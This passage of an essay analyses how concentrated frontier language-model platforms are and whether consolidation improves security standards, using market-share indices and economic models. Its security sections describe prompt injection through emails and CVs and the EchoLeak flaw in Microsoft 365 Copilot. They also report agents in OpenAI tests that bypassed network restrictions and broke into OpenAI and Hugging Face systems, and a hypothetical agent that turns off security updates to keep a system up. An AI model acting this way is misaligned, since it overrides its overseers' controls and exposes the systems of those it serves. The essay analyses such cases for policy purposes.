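# Concentration of frontier language-model platforms and its effect on security standards

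## What consolidation and governability mean for language-model platforms

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes, answers questions and increasingly operates other software. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that only a few companies do it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies are usually called frontier developers. Besides the model, they now also supply interfaces through which programmers use it, connectors to email and databases, agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out steps by itself) and stores for add-ons. A language-model platform is the model together with these products.

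Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market, and consolidation is the process by which a market becomes concentrated. Whether consolidation makes language-model platforms easier to govern depends on what governing means. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defines governing as setting rules for how people should use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding violators to account, a definition that does not include absolute control.

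### Two expectations

Some expect language-model platforms to develop as mature software did, with clearer security standards and slower change. Ball gives this expectation a strong basis. Because only a few firms build frontier systems, governments can see what they are doing without a huge increase in staff and expertise. These firms also lead the industry in capability, market share and resources, so their practices are likely to become the benchmark for the rest. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks European regulators have probably been relying on this concentration already. In his view, having a few known leaders to watch lets them keep rules narrow and place the burden on companies that can afford it.

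SQL injection offers a partial precedent from older software. In this attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Security researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a decade of leaks then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. This history shows that software can become more secure, but not that consolidation caused the improvement.

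On the rival moving-platform view, the platform will keep changing and keep adding places where trust can fail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that every component of an agent system widens the area open to attack and that the relevant standards are immature. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) adds that building tools and control software around an existing model costs little next to training one, and that published methods spread freely. A market with five models could therefore still contain an enormous number of different systems.

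Supporters of the two views can agree on how many frontier developers there are, but they disagree about whether the risk lies in the models, which few firms make, or in everything that other people attach to them. Ball's paper contains some support for both views, since he also reports that developers update model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) almost weekly.

A further objection to the maturity view concerns bargaining power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government with only one capable supplier has no leverage over it, because the government cannot credibly threaten to switch. On this account, competition is itself a tool of governance, and consolidation weakens it.

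### The layers of the market

"The AI market" is a stack of markets. The bottom layer is chips and the machines and materials for making them. Cloud companies buy chips and rent out computing power, which developers use to train and run models. Connecting software links models to outside data and tools, and applications package these parts for an office or a hospital. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) uses a coarser division into infrastructure, models and applications, but in both divisions each layer has its own suppliers and costs of entry.

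Those costs explain why one layer can be closed to new companies while the next is open. A start-up selling an office assistant can pay a developer for access to a model and begin with a small staff, but one training a rival frontier model first needs a vast amount of computing power. Money may not be enough to enter the layers further upstream. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers on a single index and found that concentration was modest for model use and cloud services but severe upstream, where one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

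Counting firms layer by layer can also mislead, because some firms operate in several layers. Google, in Corrigan's account, runs a cloud, trains models, builds applications and controls an app store. Anthropic, as he described it in 2025, trained models and sold applications but largely depended on outside companies for computing power and distribution. A single application can also involve several developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from different developers. Customers of such an application may not know which developers they depend on.

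Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart these links in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. Resources and control are concentrated at the top of the network, while use and risk are spread across the organisations below. The map is densest around the large model providers because the search started from them, and it misses private deals. Still, it shows that a rule addressed to the few firms at the top has to work through a very large number of other organisations.

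### An office assistant

A single request to an AI assistant can use every layer of the market. A hypothetical law firm with two hundred staff has an assistant that reads their mail and files. When a lawyer asks it to summarize the week's correspondence, a connector fetches the messages, and the application sends them to a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's servers.

It has also crossed the assistant's trust surface, which is all the points at which a system accepts data, instructions or access rights from a party it cannot fully verify. The inbox is the obvious example, since anybody can write to it. The surface also includes shared documents, the company that maintains the connector, and the stored credentials that let the assistant open files. If the firm connects the office calendar, it adds invitations from strangers. Permissions matter as much as inputs. The Australian Signals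 Directorate gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as one example of excessive access.

Prompt injection attacks make this surface dangerous. An outsider puts text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate. In the law firm, the text might be in an ordinary-looking email.

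Programmers fixed SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command. This fix does not carry over to language models, which receive everything as one sequence and predict what comes next, with no built-in line between instruction and data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection in the same way, and recommends limiting the damage. He reports one approach in which a model reading material from some party has no more privileges than that party. The law firm's assistant could then summarise a stranger's email but could not open client files while doing so. This protects the files but removes some of the functionality the firm was paying for.

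*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a real instance of this danger in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant of this kind. A single email could cause internal data to leak without the user clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, so customers had to do nothing. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it. Proponents of the moving-platform view can cite the new kind of flaw, while proponents of the maturity view can cite the repair, which reached every customer at once. When many users rely on the same system (a monoculture), they share both its flaws and its repairs.

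Rules for such a product come in two forms that are easy to confuse. A security standard is a written requirement for protecting systems, and a product or firm can be checked against it. David C aligns his advice with one, the baseline requirements for AI models and systems from the European standards body ETSI. A de facto standard is a technical convention that becomes common because leading firms use it, without a law or a formal standards process. The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open convention for connecting models to tools and data, could become one. Agreeing on how products connect does not settle how to protect them, so a connector can follow such a convention perfectly and still have far too much access to a firm's mail.

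Suppose the law firm wants to leave its supplier. It has set permissions, written templates and trained staff around one assistant, and it would have to redo all of that. Lock-in is the expense, effort or habit that keeps customers with a supplier even when another is better. Lock-in makes customers less able to punish poor security by leaving, but it also makes them easier for a regulator to find.

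An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer, is one alternative to a hosted platform. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a coalition of developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations that argued for this option in July 2026. The law firm could run the model and keep its mail on its own machines, but it would have to install fixes itself. Ball notes that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. The number of copies matters too, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* reports an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

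### Security and the behaviour of models

Security here means protection against intruders and misuse, while the wider safety of model behaviour concerns what a system does when nobody is attacking it. It is a security failure if a stranger's email makes an assistant disclose a contract, but a safety problem if the assistant invents a clause when summarising the contract. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions, and adds systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

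Controlling a model's behavior and securing a system are harder to separate when the model is an agent, because an agent holds access rights and acts on them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. This leaves the system open to intruders, even though no intruder caused the change.

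*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which agents in training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. No human directed the individual steps. For Hugging Face this was a break-in, whatever the cause inside the model. Tight permissions and good logs help in both kinds of case, but a filter that looks for hostile text in incoming email would not stop an agent that finds its own way around a restriction. Evidence of better security standards is therefore only partial evidence of safer behaviour.

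### Five questions about governing

"Easier to govern" covers several different things, and a market could do better on one while getting worse on another.

A security rule that covers only a few large firms may prevent fewer break-ins than their market share suggests, because some break-ins happen through parts of the system the rule doesn't cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule covers developers who supply 80 percent of all model use, but applies only to models, and that half of all break-ins come through connectors. If break-ins are spread across suppliers in proportion to use, the rule applies to 40 percent of them. Lawmakers also have to decide which developers to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, and on impact, such as a model's number of commercial users.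 A small company with a widely used model would be exempt under an employee threshold but covered under a user threshold.

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but each framework sets out a company's own plan. The frameworks amount to a common standard only if their requirements match and an outsider can check them. Work on shared rules for agents is recent. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) reports on a programme that the US standards institute began only this year. Having few firms should make agreement simpler, but Ball points out that direct exchanges of information between competitors may breach antitrust law, so the firms need a third party as an intermediary.

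Dario Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use. Few legislatures move that quickly. Whether rules can keep up depends on how long they take to revise compared with the time between product changes that undermine their assumptions, more than on the number of releases. A weekly bug fix may not affect a rule about access rights, while one new connector to a payment system may make last year's assessment worthless.

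Most people care about whether security outcomes improve, but this may be the hardest effect to measure. Reported flaws can rise because products are weaker, more people use them, or detection has improved. EchoLeak was a severe flaw that was successfully repaired, so it could be recorded as either a failure or a success. A fair measure would need to count successful attacks per unit of use, with some allowance for how hard attackers were trying.

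Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still alter the outcome. In their account, independent evaluators can inspect systems and warn of problems but cannot stop anything, a developer can slow itself but not its rivals, and a government's power ends at its border. They also propose that an authority to stop a system should count as real only after somebody has used or rehearsed that authority.

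### Why the evidence comes in pieces

No single study answers all five questions, because the answers lie in different records and different people hold them.

| Question | Records needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| How much use does a rule reach? | Use by developer, application and connector | Mostly developers and cloud companies |
| Do firms follow the same requirements? | Written standards and the results of checks | Standards bodies, auditors, the firms |
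| Do products change more slowly than rules? | Release histories and dates of legal changes | Largely public, apart from unannounced updates |
| Do security outcomes improve? | Attacks, successes and amount of use | Suppliers and customers, often in confidence |
| Can an authority make a firm change course? | Orders, contracts and tests of a power to stop | Agencies, courts, the firms |

Even with all of these records in one place, a researcher would struggle to say what consolidation had caused. There are too few frontier developers for ordinary statistics, and they are not independent cases because they face the same attackers and copy one another's practices. There is also no second market with the same technology but forty frontier developers to compare with the real one. Open-weight models are a poor comparison because they differ in who installs repairs and who can remove safeguards,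 both of which affect security. Comparing earlier years with later ones is little better, because agents, attackers and laws all changed over the same period.

Strict rules may also cause concentration, rather than result from it, by driving out small firms. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) lists regulation among the forces that favour large firms, even if unintentionally. Akimitsu reviews similar warnings from economists against inferring market power directly from concentration, which may rise only because efficient firms won customers.

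Reddy and Gujral's timeline shows only that a supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Microsoft can do this because it runs the software on its own servers, and a hosted service with fifty customers could do the same. Crediting consolidation would require evidence that large suppliers find such flaws sooner or fix them faster than small ones do.

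## How concentrated the market is in 2026

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight. One firm with 40 percent of a market adds 1,600 points, while forty firms with 1 percent each add a total of 40. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

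The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it shares with the Federal Trade Commission, defines a highly concentrated market as one with an index above 1,800. The agencies adopted that threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and later restored it. They presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. This presumption doesn't apply when a market passes 1,800 without a merger.

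Calculating the index requires deciding which products compete with one another and what to count as a share. For language models, these decisions change the result enormously.

### Estimates from 490 to almost 4,000

Akimitsu found modest concentration in model use, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests on to models from many developers. On 20 July 2026, the largest supplier there had 19 percent of use and no other reached 16 percent. The concentration index was 1,149, equivalent to about nine equal firms. Cloud services score 1,410, even though the three biggest companies hold 63 percent of that market. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that only three firms make, scores 4,174.

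Akimitsu also gives a concentration index of around 490 for frontier developers in 2025, equivalent to about twenty firms of equal size. The index is based on counts of model releases from the research group Epoch AI, so a developer with three obscure models has three times the weight of a developer with one widely used model. The figure is decent evidence that many organisations can build advanced models, but it doesn't reliably show whose models people depend on.

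Three providers took an estimated 88 percent of enterprise spending on model interfaces at the end of 2025. The estimate comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), by Tully, Redfern and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They asked 495 AI decision-makers at US enterprises what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by the scale of each application, and compared the results with published company finances.

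Their shares are 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 percent for OpenAI and 21 percent for Google. The index from those three is:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12 percent belongs to Meta's Llama models, Cohere, Mistral and smaller suppliers. They would add almost nothing to the index if they were all tiny, and 144 (12²) if they were a single firm. The index therefore lies between 2,770 and 2,914, which corresponds to about three and a half equal firms and is far above the US threshold.

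Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a good reason for caution about which company has the largest share. It matters less for the index, which doesn't depend on which company holds which share. If Anthropic and OpenAI had in fact split their combined 67 percent evenly, the index for the three firms would still be about 2,690.

Other estimates differ from Menlo's on which company leads, but they also show high concentration. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from another venture-capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56 percent of spending among the companies it surveyed. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025*, from a maker of monitoring tools for language-model applications, puts OpenAI at 55.3 percent, Google at 13.1 and Anthropic at 7.3. OpenAI and Anthropic together take 89 percent of AI start-up revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and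 OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. This figure excludes Google, which is not a start-up.

| What the estimate counts | HHI |
|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 |
| Use through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 |
| US enterprise spending on model interfaces, late 2025 | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| Enterprise spending in the a16z survey | at least 3,136 |
| Langfuse's provider shares, September 2025 | at least 3,283 |
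| Revenue of AI start-ups | at least 3,960 |

The minimum in the last row assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic split their 89 percent equally, since any other split would give a higher score.

### Why the measures disagree

Menlo's survey and OpenRouter's data cover different customers. Tully and colleagues surveyed US enterprises for Menlo, and they treat OpenRouter as an indicator of what start-ups and independent developers use. (Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter.) In their survey, Chinese open-source models account for 1 percent of enterprise use. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026, by Akimitsu's count. The two figures are eight months apart, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. A programmer who signs up to a routing service probably wants to switch between models, whereas a bank may have a contract with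 one supplier.

A model's share of spending can also differ from its share of use when prices differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap model processes 80 percent of all text at one dollar per unit and an expensive model the other 20 percent at twenty dollars. The expensive model then accounts for 83 percent of spending. A regulator worried about market power might prefer the spending figure, but one worried about how much data passes through a flawed model would want the usage figure.

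Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has 54 percent of the market for models used in coding and OpenAI has 21 percent. Those two shares alone give a concentration index of 3,357. A company that needs a model for coding may have fewer real alternatives than the overall figures indicate.

Market shares can understate concentration when one firm sells another's model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those three shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Counting the two as one supplier with 69 percent nearly doubles the index to 4,810. Customers who chose Microsoft to avoid depending on OpenAI would have gained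 less independence than they thought.

Because of these differences, no single index is correct for "the AI market". In late 2025, a rule aimed at a few developers would have covered most of the spending by large US companies. A rule that covered only US developers would have reached about a third of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

### Counting customers instead of spending

Another kind of survey asks companies which models they use at all. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), 70 percent of respondents reported using GPT, 48 percent Gemini, 29 percent Claude and 20 percent Llama. The non-profit alliance collected 300 responses from IT and security staff in summer 2025. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

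The four percentages add up to 167, so the average respondent used about 1.7 of these model families, before counting any others. The percentages can't be used as market shares, because a firm that sends 99 percent of its work to GPT and 1 percent to Gemini counts once for each. Squaring and adding them as if they were shares would give 8,445, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly, even though these organisations often use several suppliers. If every organisation used all four, the same calculation would give 40,000, four times the maximum.

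a16z asked about both use and spending, and the results show how far apart they can be: 78 percent of the companies in its survey use OpenAI's models in production, but OpenAI receives about 56 percent of the money.

If an attacker found a flaw that affected every GPT model, up to 70 percent of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents might have to check their systems, including some that also use other models. The survey can't show how many of them could move their work to a second model, because having access to a model doesn't mean having tested it as a replacement. The alliance worries that the dominance of four model families could affect resilience and lead to lock-in.

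### A change of leader

In 2023, OpenAI had 50 percent of enterprise spending on language models, Anthropic 12 and Google 7, according to Menlo Ventures. By the middle of 2025, Anthropic had 32 percent, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Llama 9 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1 (Menlo Ventures, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, 2025). Tully, Das and colleagues concluded in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) that spending was consolidating around a few closed models.

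The combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 69 percent in 2023 to 88 percent at the end of 2025, but the concentration index hardly changed. It was at least 2,693 in 2023, at least 2,131 in mid-2025 and at least 2,770 at the end of that year. The three leaders gained share from everyone else while becoming more equal to one another, and these changes had roughly offsetting effects on the index. The mid-2025 survey covered only about 150 people, so the dip may be partly noise.

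Langfuse's data suggest that the market is becoming less concentrated. OpenAI's share fell from 82.7 percent in October 2024 to 55.3 percent in September 2025, and the minimum index dropped from 6,886 to 3,283. In both sources, OpenAI lost a large part of an early lead, which counts against the view that customers are already locked in.

Start-ups are also doing well in AI applications, where entry costs less. Tully and colleagues estimate that start-ups took 63 percent of application revenue in 2025, up from 36 percent a year earlier.

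### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists have tried to work out where the market is heading from its costs. Korinek and Vipra see strong forces towards concentration. Training a frontier model is a very large fixed cost, while answering one more question costs little, so a supplier with more customers can spread the training cost further. The same model can also do many kinds of work, from writing code to planning holidays, which spreads the cost over more uses. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier training has grown about threefold a year. As the cost of entry rises, the market can support fewer developers unless revenue grows just as fast.

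One comparison is with digital platforms in the early 2000s, when years of competition and heavy losses left one or a few survivors. Network effects, one cause of that concentration, are weaker for language models than for social media because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when another person joins. User inertia, another cause, is similar. Language models also add a new cause, since a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. If that advantage compounds, competitors might eventually be unable to catch up with the leader.

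The market can also become more concentrated without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call such deals acquisitions by proxy and mention similar ones by Amazon and Google.

The market changed while Korinek and Vipra were revising their paper. Their first draft, from September 2023, described OpenAI as having most of the market and its GPT-4 as having a large technical lead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two answers and pick the better one. The top model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. By many accounts, prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI, founded in March 2023, had reached third place within seventeen months.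 Korinek and Vipra kept their warning about the future but described the market at the time as fiercely competitive.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI is not a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI has high fixed costs and low running costs per request, but note that airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and still compete. Whether an industry is a natural monopoly depends on how large its fixed costs are relative to its market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion to serve OpenAI's users, and over $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, the market has room for several firms to pay for training.

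Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that a developer willing to be slightly behind can save a great deal of money. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. Each further gain in performance also takes a disproportionate increase in computing power. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, although, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of the research that made the model possible.

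Given the threefold growth in frontier spending and the eight-month halving, a developer one year behind the leader would pay roughly a ninth of what the leader is paying at that moment, and a developer six months behind would pay about a third. A third of a billion-dollar training run is still beyond most companies. The calculation supports the claim that developers can follow a leader, but only a handful of firms have enough funding to do so.

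Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive on data. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that worked. This method depends more on good problems than on a large number of users, which weakens the loop earlier writers feared, in which users supply training data that improves the model and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib also note that customers who like different things about ChatGPT and Claude may keep paying for both.

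They concede that only three or four firms compete at the very front. Their case counts the models just behind as part of the same market, so it depends heavily on whether customers will accept one of those instead.

### How close the followers are

Open-weight models are the most important followers of closed models, and they were not far behind at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

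A short lag behind the leading models doesn't guarantee open-source models customers. In Tully and colleagues' survey, the open-source share of enterprise use fell from 19 percent to 11 percent during 2025, partly because Meta released no major new Llama model after April. They also found that companies using models for coding care more about performance than price. For those buyers, a model three months behind may be a poor substitute.

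There are signs that this changed in 2026. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a November report by the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives. The chairs found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

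Three well-known examples can't show how common the practice is, and two of them were already known in 2025, when Tully and colleagues reported that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Cursor had built an internal model on one. Revenue figures can't show it either, because a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines pays the developer nothing. As such models become more popular, a revenue-based index will increasingly overstate the paid suppliers' share of actual use.

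### Four ways the market could develop

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) treats the market's structure as unsettled. He describes four scenarios, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

Four scenarios for the market differ in whether models are interchangeable and how much they cost to build. In "Generic AI", models are interchangeable and cheap to build, so many companies can make them, as with medicines whose patents have expired, and profits move to applications. In "Brent Crude AI", named after the type of crude oil, models are interchangeable but so expensive that only very large companies can build them. In "Big AI", models stay distinct and each generation costs more than the last, so a few giants keep the frontier to themselves. In "Specialized Frontiers", models are distinct and cheap to build, and different firms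 lead in fields where they have their own data.

The 2026 evidence fits more than one of these scenarios. Large US companies send 88 percent of their spending to three suppliers, which resembles Big AI. Programmers on OpenRouter use a dozen suppliers, and more than half of their activity is on models anyone can download, which is closer to Generic AI. Both patterns could last for some time if companies keep paying for the best model for difficult work and use cheap ones for everything else.

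A government would have only a few developers to deal with under Big AI and Brent Crude AI, but could face a large and changing group under the other two scenarios. Gahntz expects suppliers of chips and computing power to do well in all four, so a government that wants to deal with a small number of companies is more likely to find them among those suppliers than among model developers.

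## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory gives reasons to expect a market with three large suppliers to be either more or less secure than one with thirty. The outcome depends on whether customers can judge security and leave a bad supplier, how much a supplier gains by being first, and what a regulator can find out and enforce.

### Competing on security

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, modelled the market for web browsers. Browsers are free and earn money indirectly, mostly from search advertising, so browser makers compete for users on quality, which Jo simplifies to security alone. In the model, everyone uses exactly one browser, so a firm can gain a user only by taking one from a rival. Users willing to switch divide among the firms in proportion to security, so a browser twice as secure as its only rival gets two-thirds of them. The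 remaining users keep their current browser.

Better security attracts users but costs money. The cost rises with the square of the security level, so doubling security costs four times as much. If each firm chooses the most profitable level given what its rivals choose, they all settle on:

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

Here s is each firm's level of security, on a scale that starts at zero and has no natural unit. B is the share of users who are locked in, n is the number of firms, a is the revenue from one user, and φ (phi) sets how expensive security is. The ratio a/φ therefore measures revenue per user relative to the cost of security. Because of the square root, that ratio must quadruple for security to double.

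The middle term, (n − 1)/n², measures how much a firm gains by doing slightly better than its rivals. When one of two equal firms improves its security by 1 percent, it gains about 0.25 percentage points of the users who are willing to switch. One of ten equal firms gains only 0.09 points, because it starts with a smaller share.

With a/φ set to 1 and nobody locked in, the equation gives these results:

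| Number of firms | Security level of each firm | Industry's total security spending, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 45% |

A monopolist spends nothing on security, since its users have nowhere else to go and there are no new ones to win. Security is highest with two firms and declines slowly as more enter. Ten firms together spend more than two do, but much of that spending duplicates the same work, and each user gets only the security of one product.

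This partly supports the maturity view. Consolidation from five firms to three raises each firm's security by 18 percent, but going from two firms to one erases that entire gain.

Lock-in can cancel the security gain from having fewer firms. If half of all users are locked in (B = 0.5), two firms each choose a security level of 0.35, which is lower than the 0.40 that five firms choose when all users are free to leave. A locked-in share of 28 percent is enough to undo the benefit of going from five firms to three. The equation uses the total number of locked-in users, whichever firm has them. A dominant firm's locked-in users therefore make its small rivals less careful too, because there are fewer users left to compete for. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reports browser data that broadly fit this pattern.

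The model's assumptions suit browsers better than AI assistants. A law firm can do without an assistant. If fear of leaks keeps a third of law firms from buying one, even a monopolist can win customers by improving its security, so the zero in the first row is too pessimistic. Jo also holds revenue per user constant, whereas a supplier of paid models with few rivals could probably raise its prices. Doubling the revenue from each user would raise security by 41 percent, which strengthens the case for concentration as long as customers can still leave. But people choose an assistant largely for how well it works, and a supplier might get more customers by spending the same money on a better model.

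*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market closer to the one for language models. One developer sells model access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use the model in a chatbot. When the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays the resulting costs. Both the developer and the agencies can buy extra safety training, which makes such mistakes rarer but has diminishing returns. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

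The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency that makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because its training helps every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the access fees it negotiates. Unlike Jo's monopolist, even a sole developer can therefore have some reason to invest in safety, though perhaps not enough. In this model, competition among the developer's customers does the most for safety, and consolidation among developers could leave that competition intact.

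### When buyers cannot see security

In Jo's model, users who switch browsers know how secure each one is. Few buyers of an AI assistant know how secure it is. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) explains the consequences with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only the bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that pays for security that buyers can't see must charge more, or earn less, for a product that looks no better than its rivals'.

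A user who can't judge security behaves like a locked-in user, because security improvements won't change their choice. Jo lists poor information as one cause of loyalty. Under Jo's equation, if nine users in ten can't judge security, two firms each choose a level of 0.16, about half of what ten firms would choose if all their customers were well informed and free to leave. Consolidation might ease the problem a little, because a bank can test three suppliers but not thirty. But publishing comparable test results could do more for security than reducing the number of firms.

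Anderson also explains why companies release insecure platforms even when they know how to make them more secure. Network effects, high fixed costs and lock-in favour a single dominant firm, so companies benefit from entering the market early. He considers the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational in such markets.

A new platform also has to attract outside programmers, and strict access controls make their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had almost no security features. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator rights or needed equally dangerous ones. According to *The Economics of Security*, a blogger's 2012 notes on a talk, Anderson later described this as a regular sequence in which vendors launch a platform that is as open as possible, even if insecure, and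 lock it down afterwards.

Connectors and agents play a role for language models similar to that of applications for Windows. An agent with full access to a mailbox is easier to build than one that must ask permission for each message. If Anderson's sequence applies, both views could be right, the moving-platform view about a platform's early years and the maturity view about its later ones.

This prediction may not apply to language models, though, because their network effects are relatively weak, which makes an early lead less valuable. It is also unclear why a supplier would improve security once it has captive customers, since Jo's equation implies that it would then have less reason to.

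Security features can protect the supplier. Anderson describes printers that check whether a toner cartridge is genuine and quietly reduce the print quality from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch if it is a competitor's. Microsoft's Passport let people use one login for many websites, but it tied those sites to Microsoft's software and stored all the users' credit card details in one place, which made it an attractive target. If a language-model platform adds controls after it has won the market, some of them may do more to keep out rival connectors than to keep out attackers.

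Legal liability can correct the incentive to neglect security. When American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks became careless. Anderson reports that American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Consolidation could make liability more effective, because a large supplier can pay for the damage it causes, while a small one may go bankrupt.

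A larger security budget has limits. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 percent, and so has only a 1 percent chance of finding the attacker's flaw. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 percent, but his assumptions imply the lower figures.) Merging two equally large security teams would raise that chance only to 2 percent. Defenders do much better when one change removes a whole class of flaws, as happened with SQL injection. If David C is right, prompt injection may have no such remedy.

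### Racing to be first

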